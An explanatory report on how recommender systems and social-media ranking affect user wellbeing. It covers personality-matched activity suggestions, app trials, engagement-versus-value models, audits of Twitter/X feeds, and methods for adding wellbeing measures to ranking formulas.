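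Writing in The Conversation, the Australian researchers argue for tailoring wellbeing programmes to personality. Their results justify asking less of introverts, but don't show that introverts would be better off with more time alone. In the US trial, a quieter week made people feel worse. A gentler option, from a summary of research at Carleton University, is to encourage introverts to go somewhere sociable without telling them how to behave. An activity recommender could easily do this, since it already suggests places and events.

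### Expected fit and experienced fit

Positive-psychology exercises are short tasks meant to raise wellbeing, such as writing a letter of thanks or doing something kind for a stranger. Researchers often measure fit by asking people how natural, enjoyable and meaningful an exercise is, which is more direct than inferring fit from their Big Five traits.

Margolis and Lyubomirsky asked these questions before each week to measure expected fit, and again afterwards to measure experienced fit. They then correlated each measure with how much the students' wellbeing differed between the extraverted and introverted weeks.

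| | Positive feelings | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fit | .12 | .08 |
| Experienced fit | .44 | .17 |

Only the correlations for experienced fit were statistically significant, and they are partly circular, because someone who has had a good week will tend to say they enjoyed the exercise. The low correlations for expected fit are more informative, because they mean that people were poor judges of what would suit them. *Personality and affective forecasting* (2013) found that introverts consistently make this kind of error. When they imagined acting extraverted, they predicted less pleasure and more self-consciousness than extraverts did, and they underestimated how much they would enjoy it.

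An app that screens out activities by asking "Does this sound like you?" may therefore remove some that would have helped. Letting users try an activity once or twice and then asking how it went should work better.

Values and goals may also be a better basis for matching than broad traits. Matz and colleagues cite a study in which spending money on others did not make people happier if they placed little value on helping others. Margolis and Lyubomirsky cite evidence that expressing gratitude works less well in cultures that put the group before the individual. In their own trial, students who wanted to become more extraverted showed a larger difference in happiness between the two weeks (r = .25). Their difference in life satisfaction was not reliably larger (r = .14). The Big Five look less promising because they mattered little in the leisure study by Kuper and colleagues.

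### What would congruence recommend to an anxious person?

Matching activities to personality makes intuitive sense for extraversion, which is partly a taste for company. An introvert, for example, may like quiet evenings. Matching makes less intuitive sense for neuroticism, because few anxious people like worrying.

In the bank study, the online workers rated gambling as the most neurotic category, followed by traffic fines, and stationery and hotels as the least. A system that matched only on neuroticism would therefore steer anxious users towards betting and away from hotels.

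Matching on all five traits reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The workers also saw gambling as outgoing, careless and unkind, so it would be the best match for someone who is anxious, sociable, impulsive and not very considerate. An app should be especially wary of suggesting gambling to that person.

Khwaja and colleagues' congruence model has the same problem in principle, because neuroticism is one of the five traits on which it compares people with their activities. Its classifier might have learned to avoid the worst suggestions, but the theory behind the model gives no reason to avoid them.

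Designers could leave neuroticism out of the match, or look for activities that reduce worry. Either way, they would give up congruence as the goal for the trait most strongly linked to life satisfaction. Matz and colleagues suggest a more limited use of matching, to choose between two products that are about equally appealing. A recommender could similarly first find activities that help people in general, then use personality to choose among them.

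### Does personalisation improve wellbeing apps?

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an app called Flourish on 486 students at three US institutions. Half were to use the app at least two days a week for six weeks, while the others waited and had only their college's usual support.

The Flourish app personalises a lot, but not by Big Five scores. A chatbot named Sunnie asks users how they feel and talks with them about it, adjusting its tone to their mood and goals. A recommendation engine built on language models then suggests activities based on the user's mood, situation and past use of the app. The activities include breathing exercises, writing down three good things, paying someone a compliment, and walking in nature. Each week the app summarises how the user's mood has changed.

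By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.33 SD. Their loneliness fell faster, and their resilience and sense of belonging rose. Their mindfulness and flourishing (a broad measure that includes meaning and relationships) held steady, while both declined in the control group. The app had no clear effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in academic work. The outcomes did not include overall life satisfaction.

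The benefits look real but modest. Six of the eight main outcomes improved significantly relative to the control group, with p-values between .020 and .047. None of the six would pass a strict correction for testing eight outcomes, which requires a p-value below about .006. Six results in the same direction are still unlikely to be luck, although the outcomes overlap and aren't independent. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and holds shares.

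The trial did not test the personalisation itself. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit could come from feeling supported or from trying to please the researchers. It could also come from the activities themselves, which might have worked just as well in a fixed order. They found no significant differences in the app's benefit by demographics or by mental health at the start, after correcting for the number of tests.

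A better comparison would give a second group the same app, but with suggestions the system had chosen for someone else. Both groups would get equally sensible activities and believe the activities were chosen for them, so a placebo effect like the one Pieritz and colleagues found would be the same in both. Any difference between the groups would then be due to the matching or to chance.

Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the 5% level, it needs roughly

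people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

A trial needs about 144 people per group to detect an effect of 0.33 SD, about the size of the whole Flourish app's effect. If personalisation adds 0.1 SD over a generic version, detecting that difference takes 1,570 per group. Measuring wellbeing before the trial would reduce these numbers, but 79 students, or even 486, are probably too few to show whether personalisation helps.

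### When to suggest something new

An activity recommender also has to decide how often to interrupt what people already do. To quantify the risk of interrupting, Uğurel and Yabe simulated 250 travellers in an imaginary city over 60 days and compared each person's outing with the one they would have chosen without a recommender.

| Recommender | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, based on ratings, popularity and distance | 44% | 40% |
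| Suggests only if expected regret is low | 52% | 31% |
| Knows everyone's preferences exactly | 53% | 28% |

The standard system harmed almost as many travellers as it helped. The cautious system did better, partly because it made no recommendation on 45% of occasions. Even a system with perfect knowledge of preferences left more than a quarter of travellers worse off, because it ignored traffic and what people would have done anyway.

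Silence has a cost too. If the system makes a suggestion with probability p, the average result is

average benefit = p × benefit of its suggestions + (1 − p) × benefit of the user's own choice

Suppose users get a benefit of 1.0 from their own choices, and a system that always makes a suggestion gives them an average of 1.2. If the system makes suggestions only in the half of cases where its confidence is highest, those suggestions might average 1.8, for an overall benefit of 1.4. If it makes them only in the 10% of cases where it is nearly certain, they might average 2.5, but the overall benefit drops to 1.15. Some caution therefore helps, but too much leaves users with little more than they would get from their own choices.

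Uğurel and Yabe's rules judge each outing separately, so they give no credit for what a user learns by trying something. Imagine a woman whose weekly swim is worth 3 to her. A dance class has a 30% chance of being worth 5 and a 70% chance of being worth 1, for an average of 2.2. On a single evening, swimming is the better choice. But if she can try the class once and go back to swimming if she dislikes it, the expected total over ten weeks is

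0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × (1 + 27) = 34.6

compared with 30 for swimming every week. With only two weeks left, the experiment isn't worth it (5.8 against 6). New suggestions therefore make most sense early on, while there is still time to benefit from a good discovery.

In *Explaining Decision-Making between Exploration and Repetition*, Coppens, De Pessemier and Martens (2024) gave 62 inactive adults an app that offered a mix of new and familiar physical activities, in random positions on the screen. People mostly chose new activities for about two weeks, then shifted towards repeating familiar ones. They were also more open to new activities in the afternoon and evening, and on Sundays.

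Part of the shift is automatic, because a new user has nothing to repeat. The model behind these findings predicted 66% of choices correctly in the test data. Always guessing "new" would have done nearly as well, since 63% of all the choices in the study were new activities. Only 34 people stayed for the full eight weeks, and the study recorded what they chose but didn't measure whether it made them feel better.

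The right balance may also depend on the activity. In an earlier analysis of the same project, users rated new simple activities, such as walking during breaks, more highly only in the first two weeks, but continued to give higher ratings to new workouts and outings such as minigolf. A habit can also stop helping. According to *Optimizing and Testing an Individualized and Adaptive Physical Activity Digital Health Intervention* (2025), the plan for a trial of a personalised walking programme, exercise programmes often work only for some people or for a limited time. An app that supports a habit should therefore keep asking whether the user still enjoys it.

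## Why can ranking by engagement fail to serve users?

Ranking by engagement fails users when they watch, click on or reply to things they would rather not have seen. How often that happens depends on the content and the kind of engagement. In a 2023 audit of Twitter, users wanted the algorithm's posts slightly more than those in a chronological feed, but they wanted its political posts less.

### One user, two decision-makers

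*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, starts with the example of a host who puts out a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love crisps, or may wish the host would take them away. If the host looks only at how fast the bowl empties, he will refill it in both cases.

Their model puts a social media user in the guest's position. The platform wants only to make users better off, but it can observe only how long they stay. Because the platform has no profit motive, any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour.

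The user views items one at a time. An impulsive self reacts to the current item, while a deliberate self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as the user's real ones. Four numbers describe the situation:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | Average value of an item to the deliberate self, while it is still interested |
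| W | Value of spending the same time on something else |
| q | Probability, after each item, that the deliberate self wants more |
| p | Probability that an item grabs the impulsive self, so that the user carries on without thinking |

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The user can leave only after an item that fails to grab the impulsive self, so a session has a wanted part followed by an overrun:

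average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If q is 0.9, the deliberate self has a one in ten chance of being done after each item, and the wanted part averages ten items. If p is 0.8, the overrun adds four more on average. Each wanted item gives the user a net benefit of v − W. Each item in the overrun costs W, because the deliberate self gets nothing from it and loses the time:

average value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

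Here are four invented feeds, with W set to 1:

| Feed | p | q | v | Average session | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.900 | 2 | 10 items | 10 |
| More gripping | 0.8 | 0.900 | 2 | 14 items | 6 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 2 | 14 items | 14 |
| Slower to deliver | 0 | 0.950 | 1.3 | 20 items | 6 |

Making the original feed more gripping lengthens sessions from 10 items to 14 but reduces their value to users by 40%. Making the feed interesting for longer lengthens sessions by the same amount and increases their value by 40%. A platform that measures only session length would count both changes as equally successful.

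The slower feed doubles the length of the session even when the user isn't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn how to pair earphones with a phone. A string of poor videos would keep that person watching longer than one good video that answers the question.

They prove that whenever the most engaging feed is clearly not the best one for the user, it is more gripping than the best feed, or it holds the user's interest for longer with items that are worth less, or both. If nothing on offer is very gripping and all items are worth about the same, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value.

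### How engagement can rise until the user quits

Suppose the platform keeps making the original feed more gripping and changes nothing else:

| p | Average session | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 items | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 items | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 items | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 items | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 items | 0 |

At p = 0.91, a session would last about 20 items and leave the user slightly worse off than not visiting. The deliberate self foresees this and stops opening the app. Until then, engagement rises in every test. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, with q and v fixed, engagement peaks where the user's value reaches zero, which in this example is at p = 10/11, or about 0.909.

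The drop is so sudden because the model has a single user who knows what a visit will be like. Real people have different alternatives to scrolling, so they would leave at different points, and the average session length among those who remained could keep rising. A platform would notice the problem sooner if it also counted how many people still visit.

Gripping content may also be more enjoyable, so it is not always bad for the user. If v is 2 + p instead of 2 in the example, the value to the user rises with engagement until p is about 0.68, where sessions last 12 items and the value is 14.7. Engagement then keeps growing until p is about 0.95, where sessions last nearly 30 items, but the value falls to zero.

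Design also affects p. Autoplay raises it by removing a moment when the user might stop. A menu of videos restores that moment but offers more temptations. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of triggering an impulsive click, a menu of ten has a 65% chance of triggering at least one.

A reminder to take a break can show whether people are staying on a feed because they want more. Those who do will carry on after the reminder, so if many leave, the feed was probably keeping them there after they wanted to stop.

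Kleinberg and colleagues did not estimate p, q or v for any real platform. Their model shows that engagement can diverge from the value users get, but measuring how far the two diverge requires data on users.

### What Twitter users said about the algorithm's choices

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected such data in February 2023, before Twitter became X. They recruited 806 US users, some of whom took part up to four times. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from each person's chronological feed.

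Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. These stated preferences may differ from what the same people would click on. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed.

The supplement from Milli and colleagues gives the answers:

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
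|---|---|---|
| All tweets: wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All tweets: unwanted | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political tweets: wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political tweets: unwanted | 16.2% | 22.0% |

The rest of the answers were "indifferent". The algorithm's tweets scored 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the chronological feed's, but its political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both feeds contained similar numbers of political tweets, so the algorithm's non-political tweets must have scored higher.

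Anger may explain the difference. Readers saw anger in 62% of the algorithm's political tweets, compared with 52% of the chronological ones. The algorithm's tweets also made people feel worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD). Across all topics, the algorithm's tweets left readers angrier (0.27 SD) but also a little happier (0.12 SD).

Ranking by engagement may not have caused all of this. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the algorithmic feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones, so he wrote roughly 8% of the tweets the algorithm showed. The news site Platformer had reported that Twitter changed its code to promote his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of the unwanted tweets were there because of that change.

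The chronological feed is also a weak baseline, because it favours accounts that post most often. Reuters appeared in it 532 times, but only 14 times in the algorithmic feed. An algorithm can beat such a feed just by showing fewer posts from the most frequent posters.

### What if users' answers decided the order?

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed for each person. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then kept the ten with the most points. The table shows averages for the three feeds, with anger and happiness scored from 0 to 4.

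| | Chronological | Algorithmic | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much users wanted the tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Anger expressed by authors | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Happiness felt by readers | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| Tweets hostile to political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% |

The 0.89 is largely automatic because the same answers were used to choose the tweets and to score them, so the other rows are more informative. The stated-preference feed had less anger and hostility than Twitter's algorithmic feed and left readers happier, although the chronological feed was still the calmest.

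The stated-preference feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about the same amount towards the other side. It also contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore give them more partisan content that they agree with. Milli and colleagues contrast this with research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced favouritism towards people's own race or religion.

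Breaking ties between wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility cut the share of hostile tweets by about two fifths, to 5.4%. The two original feeds had 2.35 tweets in common on average, which left nearly 18 different tweets per person, and people wanted about 11 of them. That was more than the number of places in the feed, so the choice among them had often been random. With the new tie-break, users wanted the tweets they were shown just as much, and their exposure to their own side did not rise.

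Twitter could choose from far more than 18 tweets, so a real feed of this kind might look different. About half of the pool came from algorithmic ranking, which may have left out polite tweets from the other side that users would have welcomed. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

### Do feeds match people's values?

Asking people about individual tweets requires many answers. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues instead asked people what matters to them in life. The Stanford-led team recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and political party. Participants rated 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, and a browser extension recorded their feeds.

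A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how those values affected the likelihood that a post from a followed account would reach the "For You" feed. The likelihood rose most for posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, and fell for posts about caring, dependability, concern for all people and protecting nature.

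The researchers measured how well posts matched users' values by comparing two rankings of the 19 values, one by importance to the person and the other by prominence in the posts. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with a correlation of .30. For the values that the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −.15, which means the algorithm had a weak tendency to promote values that were less important to the person.

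| Match with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −.23 | −.04 |
| Posts the person liked | .25 | .22 |
| Posts the person reposted | .41 | .28 |
| Posts the person replied to | −.07 | .06 |

A second study again found a mismatch for Democrats (−.20), but a slight match for Republicans (.04). Participants did not fully notice the problem. On average, both groups thought the promoted values were slightly in line with their own.

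Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. If the system counts an angry reply as interest, it will show the person more posts like the one that angered them, which provoke more replies.

Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but in the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply had up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. As a rough illustration, suppose a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, and every other kind of engagement counts the same as a like. Out of 100 actions, replies would contribute about 184 points (6.8 × 27) and everything else about 93, so replies would supply about two thirds of the total.

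The evidence for this loop is still thin. The engagement data with value labels cover 961 actions by 149 people, so if 6.8% of those actions were replies, the result for replies is based on only about 65. The study did not test whether replying to a post changes what a person sees next. The most popular posts across X were closer to Republicans' values, so an algorithm that favours popular posts could create part of the mismatch for Democrats even if they never replied to anything.

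Some accounts of the study state its findings more confidently than the paper does. In an article republished by Stuff, members of the team call the weight given to replies "the smoking gun". Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper found this kind of mismatch only for replies, and only among Democrats.

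Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has supported this idea. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke people into responding. He said X had recently multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend, which cut ragebait about tenfold. X's feed has therefore changed since Epstein and colleagues measured it in 2024.

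### How much does engagement reveal about what people want?

Engagement contains information about users' tastes. The Democrats' reposts matched their values better (.41) than the accounts they followed did (.30). Platforms also have far more engagement data than survey answers, and Milli and colleagues describe engagement as a valuable signal that stated preferences should supplement, not replace. Their audit and the study by Epstein and colleagues both suggest that the problem comes from particular kinds of engagement and particular subjects. For example, people usually repost a post to endorse it, but they may reply to attack it.

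An engagement ranking contains little information about people's wider values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-ranked feeds by the values users said they wanted to see. The new order was almost unrelated to the engagement order. The average correlation was 0.06, which means the two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

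However, stated values are a fairly vague guide. People recognised the re-ranked feed 73% of the time when it followed one value, but only 62% when it followed several. Knowing that a person cares about both tradition and independence doesn't settle how to rank a post that supports one and criticises the other.

Economists have often trusted what people choose more than what they say, partly because people may tell researchers what sounds good. Someone might ask for long investigative articles and then never open one. But participants in the Twitter audit don't seem to have been trying to sound good, since they openly said they wanted tweets that attacked their political opponents.

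*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the items that matched their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But after the ideal recommendations, they felt better off, thought their time was better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

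Under Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the ideal recommendations would be better, because the model counts only the deliberate self's preferences. That is a judgement about whose preferences matter, and a person who spends a tired evening on celebrity gossip may reasonably disagree. The choice resembles the one between feelings and life satisfaction as measures of wellbeing, since people feel enjoyment in the moment but judge afterwards whether their time was "well spent".

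Stated preferences may also depend on the feed. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 users in which the algorithmic feed raised engagement and appeared to make their political opinions more conservative. The shift lasted after people returned to a chronological feed. If a feed can change people's opinions, it can probably also change what they say they want to see. A platform that surveys its long-standing users may therefore partly be measuring the effects of its own past rankings.

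## How can wellbeing be built into a ranking formula?

The simplest way to build wellbeing into a ranking formula is to add one more prediction to the weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + λv

As before, each p is the predicted probability of a response and each w is its weight. The new quantity, v, is the predicted value of the item for the user's wellbeing, and λ (lambda) is the weight the designers give it. Suppose a platform otherwise predicts only clicks, with a weight of 1, and takes v to be the probability that the user would call a post "worth my time":

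| | Click | "Worth my time" | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 0.25 | Score if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | .30 | .20 | .30 | .35 | .40 |
| Post B | .20 | .60 | .20 | .35 | .50 |

Post A leads by 0.10 on clicks and post B leads by 0.40 on "worth my time", so B ranks higher once λ, the weight on "worth my time", exceeds 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25. At a weight of 0.25, the platform would give up one click for every four extra posts that users find worth their time. X's formula combines predicted engagements, so its λ is effectively zero.

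The right λ depends on how much engagement a platform is willing to lose, which is partly a matter of judgement. But even the weights that would keep the most users are hard to find. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a one-day workshop that included people from seven large platforms, and reports no consensus on how to estimate these weights. Each experiment needs many users for a long time, so a platform can test only a few combinations of weights. Platforms have more data on past behaviour, but that data mixes the effects of posts with differences between the people who saw them.

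Small changes in order can matter because people pay most attention to the top of a feed. In *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025), 585 people looked at screenshots of Reddit's "popular" feed and picked posts they wanted to read. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being picked by about 40%, but did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought it was. A wellbeing term can therefore change what people read by reordering posts.

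### Asking a few users and predicting the rest

The most direct source for v is a survey about a single item, such as "Was this video worth your time?" The platform shows it to a small random sample of users and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Random sampling reduces a bias found in likes and comments, which come disproportionately from a small group of very active users. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys.

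The predictions are weak, typically correlating at about .2 with people's actual answers, according to what one platform told Cunningham and colleagues. If users find 40% of posts worth their time, the standard deviation of their yes-or-no answers is √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.49. The standard deviation of a well-calibrated model's predictions is .2 times that, or about 0.10, so roughly two thirds of them fall between .30 and .50. Predictions of .20 for post A and .60 for post B would therefore be unusual. With more typical predictions of .35 and .45, B would overtake A only when λ exceeded 1.

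Weak predictions are more useful here than for judging one person's life satisfaction, because a feed can choose from many posts. If the predictions followed a bell curve and the platform picked the 10% of posts with the highest predictions, users would find about 57% of those posts worth their time instead of 40%.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a working system for short videos. Each day, some randomly chosen users see the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" and answer on a five-point scale. Facebook's main model already predicts likes, watch time and other responses to each video. A small additional model uses those predictions to estimate the probability that the user is satisfied with the video. The ranking formula then modestly boosts videos with a high estimate and demotes those with a low one.

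The new model predicted users' interests correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the rule it replaced. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The rise in engagement is more surprising than the better ratings, since the system ranks by predicted ratings. But matching someone's interests does not necessarily improve their wellbeing. For example, a man who is trying to give up gambling might truthfully answer that a betting video matches his interests "a great deal".

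Surveys can also mislead when satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates. Suppose 1,000 users are satisfied with a video and 1,000 are not, but 10% of the satisfied users answer and only 5% of the others do. The platform receives 100 good answers and 50 bad ones, and concludes that two thirds of users are satisfied. Counting each good answer 10 times and each bad one 20 times would give the correct even split.

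A platform doesn't know how often satisfied and dissatisfied users answer surveys. It can estimate response rates only for groups it can observe, such as young people or heavy users, and weight the answers accordingly. If annoyed users are less likely to answer than otherwise similar users, some bias remains. A partial correction still seems worthwhile. *USM* (2024) reports that a survey model built to reduce such biases lowered reports of bad content by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57% after launch.

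Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. According to Cunningham and colleagues, asking users whether a post angers them often gives different results from asking whether it would anger others. Most answers on five-point scales are 4 or 5, and "worth your time" is such a low bar that it barely separates good posts from very good ones. YouTube dealt with this by using mostly favourable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also search for the wording that gives the result it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

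### Quality ratings and language models

A quality rating is an item's score, which is the same for every viewer. It may come from paid raters or from a classifier trained on their ratings. A classifier can rate a post before anybody has responded to it. Google pays people to rate search results, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. The first defences against clickbait used simpler signals, such as how quickly readers came back from a page, but Stray and colleagues report that trained classifiers work better.

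A platform can also estimate a post's quality from who engages with it. An internal Facebook study from 2020 found that comments were of much higher quality when people with different political views engaged with them. This method needs no raters, but it requires an estimate of each user's politics.

The main weakness of a quality rating is that it gives each item a single score, though the same item can affect people differently. A dieting video may be harmless to most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder. Classifiers also reproduce errors in their training data. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers for "toxic" language can misclassify posts in ways that depend on race and gender.

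Adding quality to the formula matters most when quality conflicts with engagement. If the best posts also got the most clicks, a positive λ would hardly change the order. Many workshop participants had found that quality and predicted engagement conflicted, especially for political and health content. However, this conflict is difficult to measure from the posts people see. Suppose quality and clicks are unrelated among all posts, and a platform shows only posts for which the sum of the two is high enough. Any low-quality post shown must then have a high click probability, so quality and clicks will seem opposed among the posts people see.

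Language models make ratings much cheaper. *Analyzing User Preferences and Quality Improvement on Bing's WebPage Recommendation Experience* (2024) describes a system that recommends web pages from an index of more than 200 billion, which is more than any company could pay people to read. The system had learned only from clicks, which made it vulnerable to clickbait, so the team had language models label the quality of recommendations and used the labels to improve the ranking.

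Labels can also be more specific than "good" or "bad". Chan and colleagues cite a tool that uses language models to let people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. But the labels describe the post, and the same post can affect two readers differently. A language model may correctly label a runner's story as inspiring, while a reader with a chronic injury finds it discouraging. A platform would still have to survey some readers to find out how well the labels predict their reactions.

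### Why not predict life satisfaction directly?

A more ambitious design would set v to the predicted change in the user's life satisfaction. This is difficult because life satisfaction changes slowly, platforms rarely ask about it, and one post barely affects it.

By a rough estimate, a single post has a very small effect on wellbeing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) after one to six months. If a new ranking achieved the full 0.05 SD in six months, and a user saw 100 posts a day, each of the roughly 18,000 posts would contribute an average of 0.000003 SD. With the Japanese standard deviation of 2.34 points, this is less than a hundred-thousandth of a point on the 0–10 scale. The typical error in a single answer is about 1.3 points, roughly 200,000 times as much. A model would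 therefore need more answers than anyone could collect to learn which posts had helped.

A platform can get around this by predicting something that responds sooner, such as whether a session felt like time well spent, on the assumption that it leads to higher life satisfaction later. Statisticians call such a stand-in a surrogate. It is valid if the new ranking affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measure, and if improving that measure has the same effect on the outcome under the new ranking as it did before. When both hold and the relation is roughly a straight line,

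long-term effect = effect on the short-term measure × effect of that measure on the outcome

Suppose a new ranking raises the share of sessions that users call time well spent by 5 percentage points, and each extra point is estimated to raise life satisfaction six months later by 0.002 SD. The predicted gain is 0.01 SD. But if the new feed also keeps people up an hour later, the lost sleep may lower their satisfaction without affecting how they rate their sessions, in which case the prediction will be too high. The 0.002 estimate could also be wrong, because if cheerful people rate everything more generously, session ratings and life satisfaction will be correlated even if better sessions don't make anyone more satisfied.

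Past experiments that measured both ratings and later satisfaction would therefore be stronger evidence than a finding that users who give high ratings are more satisfied later, which isn't enough on its own. If the changes that raised ratings most also raised later satisfaction most, ratings would be a reasonable guide to similar changes in future. They could still fail for a new kind of change, such as introducing autoplay.

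Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which early results were misleading. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, and the terms against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts had the biggest effect. After a month, the users in this group were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube moved "trashy" or tabloid-style videos down its rankings, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, which would probably have led to the wrong choice in both cases.

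Chat assistants face the same problem of delayed outcomes, because developers train them partly on which answers people prefer at the time. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that companies offer an optional mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. Users who opt in would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation, such as whether they regret a decision. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate the assistant, then to train it if the measures prove valid. The most demanding training method would compare whole conversations by how they turned out. A less demanding one would train a model to predict the outcome from the first part of a conversation. The least demanding would score single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user see another person's point of view. Anderson and colleagues accept that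 follow-ups are noisy and raise privacy concerns, but argue that engagement and retention also shape people's lives, and nobody checks how. They have not yet tested the proposal. Some users might also dislike the mode, for example someone who repeatedly asks for reassurance about a relationship and finds that the assistant stops giving it.

### Two uses for an estimate of the user

The estimates of life satisfaction in the earlier sections describe a person, whereas v describes a person's likely response to an item. Adding a person's satisfaction to the formula doesn't change the ranking. If a system estimates that a woman's life satisfaction is 4 out of 10 and adds 4 to the score of every post, the posts stay in the same order.

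The estimate can change what she sees only by changing how much some feature of the posts counts. For example, a platform could set λ to 0.1 for users who seem satisfied with life and 0.5 for those who don't. The first group would see post A above post B (.32 against .26), and the second would see B above A (.50 against .40). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues adjusted rankings to users in this way, but based on their values rather than their satisfaction. Participants filled in a 57-item questionnaire about 19 values, and their answers set the weight of each value in the ranking. The system then reordered tweets from each person's existing feed and kept the top 20.

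Errors in the estimate cause errors in the feed. A system that used the phone-activity model, with its correlation of .18, would put about 44% of users on the wrong side of the median and give them the wrong λ. Even a correct estimate would help only if less satisfied people benefit more from posts like B, which needs separate evidence.

The other use is to compare whole algorithms. A platform randomly assigns users to the old or new ranking, some months later asks both groups about their lives, and keeps the ranking whose users give the better answers on average. The platform doesn't need to know which posts helped, and errors in individual answers largely cancel out. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue a goal. The wellbeing measures in the table are illustrations, since companies mostly use engagement and the number of active users.

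| Level | Decision | Possible wellbeing measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking formula | Which post comes first | Predicted "worth my time" answer |
| Launch test, 1–2 weeks | Whether to release a change | Satisfaction with recent sessions |
| Comparison with a group that gets no new features, 6–12 months | Whether a team met its goal | Life satisfaction |
| Company goal | What the company works towards | Share of users reporting serious harm |

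Slow measures suit the lower rows of the table, but they need large samples. The formula used earlier for personalised apps gives about 6,300 people per group to detect an effect of 0.05 SD, and 157,000 to detect 0.01 SD. An average can also hide a concentrated effect, because a 1% change across all users could come from a 10% change in a tenth of them. YouTube once tested a change designed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who did the most of it.

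For this second use, the platform should ask people how satisfied they are instead of predicting it from their behaviour. Otherwise it could repeat the exercise app's mistake of counting a change in behaviour as a gain in satisfaction.

### What platforms have tried

Facebook's move towards "meaningful social interactions" is the largest known attempt to rank by a proxy for wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results, which became public through leaked internal documents. In a 2018 test, the change increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook by 0.5%. Effects on other measures, such as satisfaction with the feed and its relevance, were barely significant or not significant. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between people with the new ranking and people who had gone without it for six months.

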